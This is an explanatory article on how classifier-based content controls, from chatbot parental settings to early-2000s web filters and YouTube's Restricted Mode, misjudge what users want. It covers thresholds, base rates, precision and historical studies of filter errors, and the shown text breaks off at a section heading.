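# User controls that run on imperfect classifiers: how faithfully they carry out what users want, and how to audit them

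## What is a classifier-based control, and how do its errors reach the user?

Many digital services let people choose what kinds of material they, or the people in their care, will see. A school can block "adult content" on its network, a social media user can hide offensive comments, and a parent can ask a chatbot to avoid sensitive subjects. The service must then decide whether each page, comment or reply is of the unwanted kind. There are too many for human reviewers to check, so the service usually uses a classifier, a program that has learned from examples to estimate whether an item belongs to a category. A classifier-based control is a setting whose effect depends on that estimate. The estimate may also be about a user, as when a service infers from someone's account behaviour that they are under 18.

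Other settings don't require software to guess. OpenAI's *Parental controls in ChatGPT*, a help page for parents who have linked their account to a teenager's, lists both kinds of setting. Parents can turn off image generation or set quiet hours, when the chatbot is unavailable, and software can carry out either instruction exactly. "Reduce sensitive content" only lowers the chance of certain responses, according to OpenAI's *Reduce sensitive content in ChatGPT*, though it appears in the same list and looks like the same kind of switch.

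A control's fidelity is how closely the system's actions under a setting match what the person who chose it would have decided case by case. A control can work exactly as designed and still lose fidelity. For example, a parent who disables image generation to keep gory pictures off a child's screen also blocks a map of the Western Front that the parent would have allowed. Parents can at least foresee this kind of loss from a blunt switch. Classifier-based controls also lose fidelity through mistaken guesses, which differ from one message to the next.

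### From a wish to an action

A hypothetical parent wants a homework chatbot to keep graphic violence away from a thirteen-year-old but still give the child full help with an essay on the Battle of the Somme. The control turns that wish into chatbot behavior through a setting, a category definition, training labels, a score, a threshold, an action and, if things go wrong, an override.

The user's intent is less definite than it sounds. A parent who wants graphic violence blocked has probably never thought about whether that includes a soldier's letter about the wounded lying in no man's land. In *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* (2023), a study of tools that let users filter their own feeds, some participants said they might not know what they wanted moderated until they ran into it. Driscoll, Chen and colleagues (2026) worked around this in *Understanding Parents' Desires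 in Moderating Children's Interactions with GenAI Chatbots* by showing 24 parents twelve simulated exchanges, including one in which a child asks whether to climb on the roof for a better view of the stars. The parents' wishes were much more specific than "allow" or "block". They wanted the chatbot to explain its refusals, ask what the child meant, correct misunderstandings and sometimes send the child to a person.

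Our parent can express all this only through the app's single switch, marked "sensitive content", which covers violence and several subjects the parent has no view on. A slider would offer more positions, but some of the participants in *Personalizing Content Moderation on Social Media* could not tell neighbouring levels apart and wanted fewer. Labels can be just as unclear. One person interviewed for *What If Moderation Didn't Mean Suppression?* (2025) complained that Reddit's "Not Safe For Work" tag "could be anything".

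The switch relies on a category definition. OpenAI publishes the definitions for its moderation models, which outside developers use to screen text and images. Its "violence" category covers content that depicts death, violence or physical injury, while "violence/graphic" covers only content that does so in graphic detail. The homework problem depends on which category the app's developers use. Any truthful account of the Somme fits the first. The second is closer to what the parent meant, although the soldier's letter might still fall inside it. OpenAI's "sexual" category explicitly excludes sex education and wellness, but neither violence category has a similar exception for history.

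A conventional classifier learns from examples that people or other programs have labelled, rather than applying the definition directly. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) describes a mixture of de-identified real-world data, expert annotation, synthetic examples and active learning, which selects for labelling the examples likely to teach the model most. If the annotators for the homework app saw a great deal of film gore and hardly any field-hospital memoirs, their classifier will have learned little about the difference. Newer systems can instead give the written policy to a large language model. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes such a system at the image-sharing platform Pinterest, which uses it to measure how much violating content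 people see. To test the model, the company's policy experts label a reference set, and the model's labels have to agree closely enough with theirs before anyone relies on it.

For each new item, the classifier then produces a score, typically between 0 and 1. The score measures how confident the model is that the item belongs to a category, not how severe the item is. In OpenAI's illustration, a single frame from a war film scores above 0.8 for violence, which means the model is confident that the frame is violent, not that the frame is extremely violent. A bloodless but unmistakable bayonet charge can score higher than a horrifying passage that describes violence indirectly. A parent who wants to block only the worst material therefore can't do it just by having the app act on high scores, because the items the model is surest about aren't necessarily the worst.

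The threshold turns the score into a yes or a no. Google's *Thresholds and the confusion matrix*, a page from an introductory machine-learning course, gives the example of a spam filter that scores one email at 0.99 and another at 0.51. A threshold of 0.5 sends both to the spam folder, while a threshold of 0.95 sends only the first. The parent never sees the threshold. The same threshold can also give different results over time, because OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its scores and warns developers that rules built on them may need recalibration. A homework app that handled the Somme sensibly in September could handle it differently in November, even if no one in the family changed a setting.

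The same flag can lead an app to refuse the whole essay, drop one quotation, add a warning or notify the parent. OpenAI advises developers to use the scores as signals for their own policy rather than block content automatically, partly because a polite refusal can itself trigger a flag if it discusses the harmful thing. OpenAI's scores arrive only once the full reply exists, so an app that displays a reply as the model writes it and relies on these scores alone would hide a gruesome passage after the child had read it.

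That leaves the override, a way to reverse a wrong decision. If the child can send an unblock request, the parent has to notice it, understand it and answer before the essay is due. If the only override is to turn the switch off, the family has to choose between the homework help and the protection, a choice the parent was trying to avoid.

### The setter and the person affected

The setter is the person or body that chooses a setting, and the person affected is whoever experiences its results. An adult who mutes gore in their own feed is both. When a parent, school or employer chooses a setting for someone else, the setter and the person affected are different.

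The split makes mistakes harder to discover. When the control blocks something the parent would have allowed (overblocking), the child sees a refusal but cannot tell that it was a mistake. When it lets through something the parent wanted stopped (underblocking), the child sees an ordinary reply. A parent who does not read the conversations sees neither the refusal nor the reply. Complaints reveal only some of these mistakes because, as Dobi and colleagues point out, some users do not report violating content that they went looking for.

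An obvious objection to fidelity is that it takes the setter's intent as its standard, whatever that intent is. If a different parent wanted no mention of war in the house at all, a chatbot that refused every question about the Somme would have perfect fidelity, and the child would fail the assignment. General Comment No. 25 (2021), from the United Nations Committee on the Rights of the Child, sets standards for content controls, and a control with perfect fidelity can fail all of them. It says that content controls and school filters should only stop harmful material from reaching children and should not restrict their access to information. It also says that any restriction should be necessary and proportionate, and that the reasons should be explained to children in language suited to their age.

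It seems better for fidelity to measure only whether the control does what the setter wanted, and to ask separately whether the setter should have wanted it. If the definition of fidelity also included the child's interests, a poor score could mean a bad classifier or an overbearing parent, and nobody could tell which from the score alone.

### Counting the errors

Suppose the homework app handles 10,000 messages and 100 of them, or 1%, belong to the graphic-violence category. That share is the base rate. The classifier correctly flags 90% of those 100 messages and wrongly flags 1% of the rest.

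| | Belongs to the category | Does not belong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 90 | 99 | 189 |
| Not flagged | 10 | 9,801 | 9,811 |
| Total | 100 | 9,900 | 10,000 |

A wrongly flagged message is a false positive and a missed one is a false negative. Three ratios describe the classifier's performance:

- False-positive rate = wrongly flagged ÷ all that do not belong = 99 ÷ 9,900 = 1%
- False-negative rate = missed ÷ all that belong = 10 ÷ 100 = 10%
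- Precision = rightly flagged ÷ all flagged = 90 ÷ 189 ≈ 48%

So more than half of the blocks are mistakes, even though the classifier labels 98.9% of messages correctly. Accuracy is a nearly useless measure here, because a program that never flagged anything would be right 99% of the time.

The low precision comes from the base rate. Harmless messages outnumber the others by 99 to 1, so wrongly flagging even a small fraction of them can produce more false flags than correct ones. If only 0.1% of messages belong to the category, the same classifier flags 9 correctly and about 100 wrongly, and precision drops to about 8%. In *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes*, Ho, Khushu and Raza (2026) apply the same arithmetic to alarms about faked video and voice calls, and want evaluators to state the base rate whenever they report precision. For rare categories, the false-positive rate matters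 far more than the share caught. Dobi and colleagues calculate that at a base rate of 0.1%, a false-positive rate of 0.1% makes about half of all detections false.

Base rates this low are realistic. Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) put the prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook at 0.20–0.21% in the second quarter of 2026. At a base rate of 0.2%, the example classifier would have a precision of about 15%. Meta reports precision of around 91% for its enforcement on Facebook as a whole. To reach that figure at a 0.2% base rate while still catching 90% of the items in the category, a classifier could wrongly flag only about one harmless item in 5,600. The comparison is rough, because prevalence describes what people saw after Meta had already removed a good deal of content, and because human reviewers share in the enforcement. Still, it shows roughly how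 small the false-positive rate has to be for most blocks to be correct.

All of these ratios depend on who decides what "really belongs" in the category. Meta's *Precision* (2025) explains that the company samples the content it has acted on and has people label it again under its own policies, sometimes with two reviewers and a third to break ties. "Correct" therefore means correct by Meta's category definition. The parent with the Somme essay may define the category differently from the app. If the app's definition covers all depictions of death in battle, flagging a plain account of the fighting is correct by the developers' standard but overblocking by the parent's. If 30 of the 90 "rightly flagged" messages are history that the parent would have allowed, precision by the parent's standard is 60 ÷ 189, or about 32%, even though the classifier has made no additional errors by the developers'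 standard. A published error rate doesn't measure this gap between the parent's intent and the category definition. Measuring fidelity requires filling in the same table with the judgments of the person who set the control.

The adjustment can also go the other way. Dobi and colleagues write that when Pinterest's experts looked at items their labelling model had wrongly marked as violating, they typically found borderline material and rarely anything plainly innocent. Some of the 99 false positives in the table may be borderline items that a cautious parent would not mind losing. The number depends on the parent, and nobody can work it out from the classifier's scores.

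### Thirty messages in a row

A single wrong refusal can derail a conversation, and even a 1% false-positive rate per message adds up over many messages. If a classifier wrongly flags a share *f* of harmless messages, and errors are independent, the chance of at least one wrong block in *n* harmless messages is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. If the child sends thirty harmless messages and *f* is 1%, this gives 1 − 0.99^30, or about 26%. If the app also checks the chatbot's thirty replies, the chance rises to about 45%.

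In *FLAME*, Bakulin, Kopanichuk and colleagues (2025) compared this formula's predictions with results from a chatbot that gives medical advice. For five messages at a 1% error rate, the formula predicts a wrong block in 4.9% of sessions, or 9.5% if the system checks both sides of the conversation. In use, the share of sessions with a reported false positive was only about 1.8 times the per-message rate. They attribute this to users mostly staying on safe topics, where the classifier seldom errs. The count misses users who met a wrong block and didn't report it, but the gap is wide enough to suggest that the formula's independence assumption does not hold.

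We should expect it to fail, because a conversation tends to stay on its subject and classifiers make more mistakes on some subjects than on others. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Association Biases in LLM Moderation Over-Sensitivity*, tested eleven language models, now a few generations old, on harmless online comments. All eleven wrongly flagged comments more often when they contained offensive words. In three models that the researchers examined more closely, false alarms on short comments without such words were associated with particular themes, including politics and conspiracy. Adding a cue about the topic before a comment also measurably changed how often the models got it wrong.

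Suppose one conversation in ten concerns a subject on which the classifier wrongly flags 10% of messages, and the classifier makes no such mistakes elsewhere. The average false-positive rate is still 1%, but fewer than 10% of all thirty-message conversations now contain a wrong block, well below the 26% that independence predicts. Among the conversations on the affected subject, about 96% contain at least one wrong block, and the average is three. The independence formula therefore overstates the risk for most families but greatly understates it for the family with the Somme essay. Rephrasing the question may not help that family much, because the new wording is still about the Somme.

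### What a threshold can and cannot fix

The homework company could respond to complaints by raising its threshold, so that fewer messages would be flagged, rightly or wrongly. The classifier in the table might then wrongly flag only 20 harmless messages instead of 99, and catch 70 of the 100 violent ones instead of 90. Precision would rise from 48% to 78%, but the number of violent messages getting through would triple. Lowering the threshold has the opposite effect. No setting is right for everybody, because parents differ in how many lost homework answers they would accept to spare a child one gruesome passage. Google similarly warns in its course page that the intuitive cut-off of 0.5 works poorly when one kind of mistake is worse than the other, or when one class is much rarer.

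In early 2025, Meta raised the thresholds of its automated enforcement systems after estimating that one or two of every ten removals might be mistakes, according to its *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025). It also turned off the systems that erred most, fed better signals into others and in some cases added layers of review. Enforcement mistakes in the United States fell by half. The prevalence of violent and graphic content on Facebook rose from 0.06–0.07% to about 0.09%, which Meta attributed partly to more people sharing such material and partly to the effort to reduce mistakes. Prevalence in most other categories barely changed. The trade-off appears in these numbers, but Meta changed so much at once that nobody can tell how much the thresholds contributed to either change.

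Some of those changes involved better signals, which can help a classifier separate the two groups more cleanly and so reduce both kinds of error. Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) reports that in early tests, new AI systems for detecting adult sexual solicitation caught more than twice as much violating content as human reviewers did, with over 60% fewer mistakes. Better training examples can have a similar effect. OpenAI added 69,000 synthetic examples to the training data of an earlier moderation model and raised its score on hateful content from 0.417 to 0.551, on a measure that summarises precision and the share caught across all thresholds (1 would be perfect). Because the measure covers every threshold, changing the threshold could not have produced that gain.

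Rewriting the category can also help, and it may be the most helpful change for the parent with the Somme essay. The app's developers could decide to allow first-hand historical accounts and to block a roleplay in which the child's character slowly bleeds to death, which half the annotators used to let through as fiction. They would have to relabel their examples and retrain the classifier. At the same threshold, the classifier would then let the soldier's letter through more often and block the roleplay more often.

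## How often have web filters been wrong?

Published tests of web filters, the programs that schools, libraries and parents use to block categories of website, go back more than twenty years. *Calculating Error Rates For Filtering Software*, an article from the early 2000s, cites American surveys in which 95% of schools, 43% of public libraries and 33% of teenagers' parents used filters. Both critics and defenders of filters tested them repeatedly, and one review, promoted by the National Coalition Against Censorship (NCAC), analysed almost 100 tests and studies. The published error rates run from below 1% to 99%, and much of that spread comes from differences in what the testers counted.

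### How a page got onto the list

When a user requested a page, a typical filter of 2001 looked up its address in a list the vendor had compiled beforehand, without reading the page itself. It blocked the page if the list put it in a category that the school or library had switched on. *American Library Association v. United States* (Becker, 2002) sets out a trial court's findings, including a detailed account of how vendors made these lists. The lawsuit concerned the Children's Internet Protection Act (CIPA), which makes filters a condition of some federal funding for American schools and libraries. The three-judge court heard twenty witnesses on the library requirement and struck it down, but the Supreme Court later restored it.

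The three vendors that gave evidence had lists of between 200,000 and 600,000 addresses. They found candidates by typing keywords into search engines, following links from directories, checking newly registered domain names, buying lists from other firms and mining the logs of their own customers' browsing. Software then followed the links on those pages to find more. Each round turned up fewer new sites than the last, because links tend to lead back to the same sites. The search engines read only text, so a page of explicit photographs with no words could go undetected.

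Next, software sorted the candidates. Some programs only looked for keywords. More advanced ones, early versions of the scoring classifiers behind today's controls, learned from sorted examples how much weight to give each word or feature of a page.

All three vendors also had people review some or all of the pages, but each employed only eight to a few dozen reviewers. One vendor received 10,000 to 30,000 pages a day, of which software alone categorised 2 to 3%. Even forty people sharing 10,000 pages a day would have had about two minutes per page. When the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group, and the Online Policy Group later checked vendors' labels for a study of schools, they reported that every 100 pages took a full day (EFF, 2003). Becker expected hurried reviewers to make mistakes out of boredom and to block some pages just to be safe.

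To save time, vendors often labelled a whole site by its front page, so the label also covered pages such as the interviews with politicians on Playboy's site. A single section could also determine the label for a whole site. N2H2, the maker of a filter called Bess, put all of the news and culture magazine Salon under "Sex, Profanity" because it ran a regular column about sex. Some list entries blocked a numeric internet address, which hundreds of thousands of unrelated sites might share. Vendors also blocked services that translated web pages or stored copies of them, since a user could reach almost anything through them.

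Once vendors had classified a page, they rarely looked at it again. If a pornographic site closed and its IP address was reassigned to a florist, the florist would probably stay blocked until somebody complained. Someone had to notice the block first, but the vendors kept their lists secret and didn't usually tell site owners that they were on them. A mistake on a filter list could therefore last for years, whereas a chatbot's classifier evaluates each new message separately, so its mistakes can come and go as the wording changes.

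### What stricter settings achieved

Someone setting up a filter usually had to choose how strict to make it. The clearest evidence on that choice comes from Richardson, Resnick and colleagues, in *Does Pornography-Blocking Software Block Access to Health Information on the Internet?*, which the *Journal of the American Medical Association* published in December 2002. They imitated teenagers searching the web, with 24 searches for health information and 6 for pornography. Among the results they identified 2,467 health sites, 516 pornographic sites and 1,004 that were neither. They then tested seven filters, six of them common in schools and libraries and one sold for home computers, each at two or three levels of strictness. These were the average results:

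| Setting | Pornography blocked | Health information blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Least restrictive | 87% | 1.4% |
| Moderate | 90% | 5% |
| Most restrictive | 91% | 24% |

Going from the loosest setting to the tightest stopped 4 percentage points more of the pornography and about 23 points more of the health information. In the researchers' collection, that is roughly 21 more pornographic sites and 560 more health sites, or about 27 health sites for each extra pornographic one. The last step was by far the worst bargain, since going from moderate to most restrictive gained a single point of pornography blocking and cost 19 points of health information. (The ratio of 27 to 1 depends on how many sites of each kind the researchers had collected. The percentage points don't.)

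Even at the loosest setting, meant to block only pornography, the filters blocked about 10% of the health sites found with some search terms about sex or homosexuality, such as "condoms", "safe sex" and "gay". That is about seven times the average rate for that setting.

Some of the loss at the strictest level came from the settings rather than from errors by the software. The tighter settings switched on more categories, and a page about drugs or sex education might correctly fit one of them. In a news story carried by Government Technology, Victoria Rideout, who co-wrote the study, blamed the extra categories, saying that "a lot of youthful, mainstream information gets blocked". At their most restrictive settings, some of the filters blocked a page of facts about genital herpes from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. If a librarian picked the strictest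 level to stop more pornography, the filter would have blocked the extra categories as described, but very little additional pornography.

The Kaiser Family Foundation, which sponsored the study, concluded in *See No Evil* (2002) that filters can block pornography without seriously impeding access to health information, provided they are not set to their most restrictive levels. But many schools, libraries and parents did use the most restrictive level, according to InternetNews' *Study*, a news report of the time.

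A few years later, tests for another lawsuit found a similar trade-off between products. The US Justice Department was defending the Child Online Protection Act (COPA), which required commercial pornography sites to check visitors' ages, and it had to show that nothing less restrictive, such as filters at home, would do the job. The government had argued in the library case that filters worked well, but now its case was stronger if they didn't. Philip Stark, a statistician, describes how he designed the tests in *The Child Online Protection Act and Internet Content Filtering*. He drew random samples of pages from the indexes of the Google and MSN search engines, along with the results of searches that people had actually made. A consulting firm's team viewed and categorised the pages and ran them through fifteen filter configurations.

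On the pages from the two indexes, the SafeEyes filter missed 15 to 16% of the adult pages and blocked about 3% of the clean ones. AOL's filter, on its "mature teen" setting, missed only about 9% of the adult pages but blocked about 23% of the clean ones. It therefore blocked about 7 percentage points more of the adult pages than SafeEyes did, but also about 20 points more of the clean ones. Verizon's filter was worse than SafeEyes on both measures, missing over 40% of the adult pages and blocking more of the clean ones.

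Stark's overblocking figures are too high in one respect and too low in another. AOL's setting was also meant to block violence, so blocking some of the "clean" pages was correct by its own definition. But Stark tested overblocking only on pages with no nudity or reference to sex, which excluded the sex-education pages that the filters in Richardson and colleagues' study had so much trouble classifying.

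The two studies seem to disagree about whether the choice of product matters. Richardson and colleagues found only small differences between products at the same setting. At the loosest setting, for example, products missed between 10% and 16% of pornography. In Stark's index samples, products missed between about 9% and 60% of adult pages. The most likely explanation is that vendors had covered the popular parts of the web much better than the rest. When Stark looked at the results of 685 very popular searches, the range narrowed to between 1% and 13%. Richardson and colleagues simulated a teenager typing ordinary words into a search engine, which would mostly have turned up pages that every vendor had already found.

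### What share of the blocks were mistakes?

Studies use "overblocking rate" to mean two different things, and the two figures can differ greatly for the same filter. Richardson and colleagues, like Stark, divided the wrongly blocked pages by all the harmless pages they tested, which gives the false-positive rate. Becker divided the wrongly blocked pages by all the blocked pages, which gives the share of blocks that were wrong, or one minus the precision.

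For its *Study of Average Error Rates for Censorware Programs*, Peacefire, a group that campaigned against filters, ran the first 1,000 working .com addresses through a filter called SurfWatch. SurfWatch blocked 51 of them. Peacefire judged that 42 of the 51 were not pornographic and announced an error rate of 82%, which is the share of blocked sites that were blocked wrongly. The share of harmless sites that were blocked was about 4%. The 82% is the relevant figure for a librarian deciding whether to believe a "blocked" screen, while the 4% is more useful to a webmaster worried about ending up on the list.

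In the library case, the government's expert, Cory Finnell, also measured the share of blocks that were wrong, using the logs of three public libraries. He and three helpers looked at every site the filters had blocked over periods of three days to a month. By the vendors' own category definitions, 6.3% of the blocks were mistakes in Tacoma, Washington, 14.6% in Westerville, Ohio, and 5.4% in Greenville, South Carolina. Becker treated these figures as minimums. Patrons knew that the filters were running and may have avoided borderline sites. Finnell counted each site once, however many people had tried to visit it. He kept no copies of the pages, so when opposing lawyers produced harmless-looking examples that he had marked as rightly blocked, he could only answer that they must have changed since.

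Greenville used N2H2's software, and two other groups tested the same company's filter at around the same time. All three counted the share of blocks that were wrong, by standards close to N2H2's own:

| Test | Where the pages came from | Blocks judged | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finnell, for the government | Sites that library patrons tried to visit | 1,607 | 5% |
| Peacefire | .com addresses | 26 | 27% |
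| EFF, sexual categories only | Search results for school subjects | 34 | 85% |

Much of this pattern would appear even if all three groups had been fair, because the base rate of pornography was probably very different in the three places. Bias may also have contributed, since the government wanted a low number and the other two groups wanted high ones. The samples were also small. With only 26 blocks, Peacefire's 27% is compatible with a true rate from about 14% to 46%.

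A larger share of a filter's blocks are wrong when fewer of the pages it checks are pornographic. If a filter catches 90% of pornographic pages and wrongly blocks 0.5% of all others, about 5% of its blocks are wrong when one page in ten is pornographic, 35% when one in a hundred is, and 85% when one in a thousand is. Some library patrons look for pornography, but a search for the branches of government returns hardly any, so almost every page a filter blocks as pornographic in that search will be a mistake. EFF's totals are consistent with this. Of 973,215 pages that its searches returned, Bess blocked at most 2,407 as "Pornography" or "Sex". If about five in six of those were mislabelled, as in EFF's sample, Bess wrongly blocked only about one page in 500 under those labels.

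Stark's data show the same effect with one filter and one team of testers. In the search-engine indexes, where 1.1% of pages were adult, AOL's filter blocked 22 or 23 clean pages for every adult page it blocked. Among the results of the most popular searches, where 14.1% were adult, it blocked only about 1.1 clean pages for every adult page. Its false-positive rate was similar in both, at about 23% in the indexes and 20% in the popular results.

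A filter's error rate on one collection of pages is therefore a poor guide to its error rate on another. This is a serious problem when testers choose the pages themselves. In the library case, experts on both sides built lists from keyword searches. Chris Hunter, who testified for the plaintiffs, used 200 pages, half of them from sites on subjects such as safe sex, gambling and hate speech. Chris Lemmons, for the government, collected 197 explicit sites by searching Google for explicit phrases and following links. Becker gave both studies little weight because neither list was random or resembled what library patrons visit.

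### What got through

The choice of denominator is just as much of a problem for underblocking rates. Finnell sampled sites that the filters had let through and checked how many should have been blocked. He found one of 159 at Westerville and three of 254 at Greenville, and reported underblocking rates of 0.6% and 1.2%.

Becker rejected these figures, using an example. Suppose a sample of 1,010 sites contains 10 pornographic ones, and the filter blocks 8 of them and nothing else. It has missed 2 out of 10, or 20%. By Finnell's method, it has missed 2 out of the 1,002 sites that it let through, or 0.2%. Finnell's method does measure how likely a site that gets past the filter is to be pornographic, but even a filter that blocked nothing would score about 1% on Becker's sample.

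Richardson and colleagues' averages imply that filters of the period let through 9 to 13% of pornographic sites, depending on the setting. Stark found that Norton's filter missed more than half of those in the search-engine indexes. Which figure matters depends on how a child comes across pornography. A child who finds it by accident will probably do so through a popular search, where Norton's default setting missed about 10%, but one who is looking for it can keep searching until the filter misses an obscure site.

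EFF looked for pages the filters had missed among its school-subject results by searching the text of unblocked pages for explicit words and examining any page with three or more. It found nine different pages that CIPA would probably have required the filters to block. Nine is a minimum, because EFF did not search for images, the only material CIPA covers.

### Whose idea of a mistake?

David Biek, head librarian at Tacoma's main library, sampled 786 of the blocks made by the library's filter, Cyber Patrol, in October 2000. He found that 2% were wrong by Cyber Patrol's definitions and 4% were wrong by the library's own internet policy. The second figure is closer to a measure of fidelity because the library was the setter.

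Finnell examined the same product at the same library ten months later, with the same categories switched on. Also using Cyber Patrol's definitions, he found an error rate of 6.3%, three times Biek's. Part of the gap may come from how they counted. Biek sampled individual blocks, so a pornographic site that many patrons tried to visit could appear many times and lower his error rate, whereas Finnell counted each site once. They may also have judged pages differently, but nobody can check because neither man saved the pages he looked at.

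Results varied even more in the school study. EFF searched the web for the topics in the official curricula of California, Massachusetts and North Carolina and ran every result through Bess and SurfControl, a rival filter. Bess blocked 3.24% of the pages with the settings one public school used. SurfControl blocked 0.36% with the categories that EFF thought schools were most likely to use, and 70% with every category switched on. Hardly any school would switch on every category, since that would include blocking "Education".

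EFF then reported two error rates for samples of the blocked pages. By the vendors' own definitions, about 30% of Bess's blocks carried the wrong label, as did 58% of SurfControl's. Between 97% and 99% of the blocks were unnecessary under CIPA, but this second rate mostly measures how much more the school's settings blocked than the law required. Nearly 60% of the labels on Bess's blocks were "Free Pages", for anything on a free hosting service, or "Electronic Commerce". Bess correctly labelled a page about one school's community partners as "Free Pages", so the fault lay with the category or with whoever had switched it on.

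Some of EFF's more striking results come from very few pages. Both filters blocked 100% of the pages for a topic on the Populists, a political movement of the 1890s, but there were only five, all copies of one page about National Socialists. As EFF acknowledged, many of its search phrases were also so specific that they returned copies of the curriculum itself, which few pupils would be looking for.

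Vendors also disagreed about individual pages. For the plaintiffs in the library case, Benjamin Edelman, then a Harvard student, ran more than 500,000 addresses through four leading filters with only their sexual categories switched on. He took most of the addresses from parts of the Yahoo directory unrelated to sex, such as "Government". At least one filter blocked 6,777 of them, and all four blocked a site about bad breath. N2H2 listed a Buddhist nun's home page under "Nudity" and a fly-fishing outfitter in Alberta under "Pornography".

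Joseph Janes, who taught library science, had a team of reviewers check a random sample of Edelman's pages. They judged that a librarian might reasonably send a patron to 474 of the 699 pages, or 68%. The government had some grounds for objecting that the process inflated the total, because a page with two "yes" votes was settled while a page with a "no" was reviewed again. Becker accepted that at least a few thousand of the blocks were mistakes by any of the proposed standards. But these results can't be used to calculate a general error rate, because Edelman's addresses were not a random sample of the web and the plaintiffs' lawyers had added and removed some.

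Edelman published his list in October 2001, and a SurfControl employee visited the page. When Edelman retested the filters in early 2002, SurfControl's Cyber Patrol had unblocked about 93% of the pages it had blocked before. N2H2 was still blocking 55% of the pages it had blocked before, and Websense 76%. Becker inferred that SurfControl had conceded 6,302 mistakes, but that number is 93% of all 6,777 pages, including those that only other filters had blocked, so the true number must be lower. Even so, the retest suggests that outside scrutiny could get many errors corrected within months if the vendor was paying attention.

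### What parents believe about their filters

These measurements describe products sold between about 2000 and 2006. Filters have changed a great deal since then, and parents now also rely on the controls built into phones and browsers. Tutor (2025) reports in *Parents’ Survey* that the most recent earlier study of filters' effectiveness dates from 2017. The paper's own data come from January 2025, when a polling firm asked 1,001 American parents who use filters how well they thought the software worked, but did not test the software. The Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank that campaigns for laws requiring pornography sites to check ages, commissioned the survey, and Tutor uses the results to argue that filters are not enough.

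Some 51% of parents said that their filter works 100% of the time, 42% said most of the time and 6% said some of the time. Tutor's introduction describes the last two groups as 48% of parents admitting that filters block obscene content "rarely or only some of the time", but the paper's own chart does not support that, since most of them answered most of the time. The question printed with the chart also asks about "other forms of content" that parents don't want a child to see, so the answers may not be about pornography at all.

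The parents' other answers don't fit well with so much confidence. Seventeen percent said their child had come across pornography by accident while the filter was on, and 11% were unsure. Eighteen percent said their child could turn off or get around the filter. Parents can report only what they know about, and children who have seen something forbidden have good reason not to tell them.

The sample probably makes filters look better than a sample of all parents would, because parents who had given up on filters could not take part. *Exploring the Feasibility and Acceptability of Technological Interventions to Prevent Adolescents' Exposure* cites research in Australia, Britain and the United States in which very few parents had used filters, often because they thought the software was ineffective and easy to bypass.

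Even these fairly satisfied users reported a lot of overblocking. According to Tutor, 56% said that their filter overblocks medical information, 53% said the same of information about healthy relationships, and 65% of information about drugs and alcohol. The 56% is a share of parents, while Richardson and colleagues' 1.4% is a share of pages, so the gap between them doesn't show that filters have become far worse. A parent needs to run into only a few wrong blocks to report overblocking. Even if a filter wrongly blocked only 1.4% of health pages, at random, about half of all families would meet at least one wrong block within fifty health pages.

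## Why do filters block health and LGBT information more often than other material?

School filters block games and social media far more often than anything about health or sexuality. The complaint about health and LGBT information concerns the rate at which filters block harmless pages, which is higher for pages about sex or sexual orientation. Richardson and colleagues found this pattern among health sites, even at the loosest filter setting.

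A school's filter may block a clinic's page about chlamydia for any of three reasons. First, the classifier may put the page in the wrong category because it shares much of its vocabulary with pornography. Second, the vendor may have designed the categories badly, either by grouping sexual-health pages with explicit sites or by giving a harmless category a name that makes schools think it is explicit. Even a classifier that never made a mistake would reproduce these faults. Third, the school may know what the filter's "sex education" category contains and deliberately block it.

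| Cause | How to recognise it | What would fix it |
|---|---|---|
| Classification error | The page does not fit the vendor's own definition of the category | Relabelling the page or improving the classifier |
| Category design | The page fits the definition, but the category also holds very different pages, or its name misleads | Splitting, renaming or removing the category |
| Deliberate choice | The setter knows what the category contains and still blocks it | Persuading or overruling the setter |

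Classification errors and badly designed categories both lower a filter's fidelity. If the filter blocks health or LGBT information because someone deliberately chose to block it, fidelity isn't reduced, so anyone who objects to the result has to object to the choice itself.

Students can't tell which cause led to a block, because they all see the same screen. *Schools Were Just Supposed To Block Porn*, a 2024 investigation by the technology news organisation The Markup, describes three students in Rockwood, a Missouri school district. One was collecting pictures of eyes for an art project, another was reading about the *Odyssey* and a third was researching trans rights. All three got a message citing the filtering requirements of CIPA or the district, without specifying which. To find the cause, someone needs to see the page, the vendor's label for it and the definition of that label, and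 then ask the school whether it meant to block pages like that.

### YouTube's changing explanation

Even a company can take months to work out why its own filter blocks something. In 2010, YouTube introduced Restricted Mode, an optional setting that hides videos on "mature" topics. It was intended for schools, libraries and anyone else who wanted a more limited service. An automated system assesses the videos. In March 2017, video makers complained that Restricted Mode was hiding LGBT videos with nothing explicit in them.

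YouTube first responded as if it had meant to hide the videos. It said on Twitter that LGBT videos were available in Restricted Mode, but that "videos that discuss more sensitive subjects may not be" (quoted in The FADER's *YouTube Has Issued A Statement Following Complaints Over Hidden LGBTQ Videos*, 2017). A day later it apologised and blamed classification errors. Johanna Wright wrote in *Restricted Mode*, a post on the company's blog, that the system sometimes made mistakes about "context and nuances". Her examples included the videos "Her Vows" and "Coming Out To Grandma", which staff had since reviewed by hand and restored.

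In April, YouTube's *An update on Restricted Mode* reported that engineers had fixed a fault and that 12 million more videos were now available in the mode, including hundreds of thousands with LGBT content. The company also opened a form for reporting wrongly hidden videos and published clearer guidelines. In June, YouTube's *A Message on Pride and LGBTQ Initiatives* said that Restricted Mode had wrongly hidden kissing at weddings, personal accounts of difficult events and speaking out against discrimination, and that the guidelines had been changed to allow them explicitly.

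That last change suggests that the category definition was partly at fault. Under the April guidelines, a video that described in detail a crime resulting in serious injury might be hidden even if it showed nothing graphic. A video of a man calmly describing a homophobic attack that put him in hospital could therefore have been hidden correctly under those rules. In that case, a more accurate classifier would still have hidden the video until the rules changed.

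It is harder to tell whether Restricted Mode hid LGBT videos at a higher rate than others, because YouTube gave no figure for their share of its videos. The "hundreds of thousands" of LGBT videos among the 12 million restored were between about 2% and 8% of the total. That would be disproportionate if LGBT videos made up 1% of YouTube, but not if they made up 10%. Only about 1.5% of YouTube's daily views came from people who had the setting turned on, and many of them may have been students and library users who had not chosen it themselves.

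### Schools that misread the category

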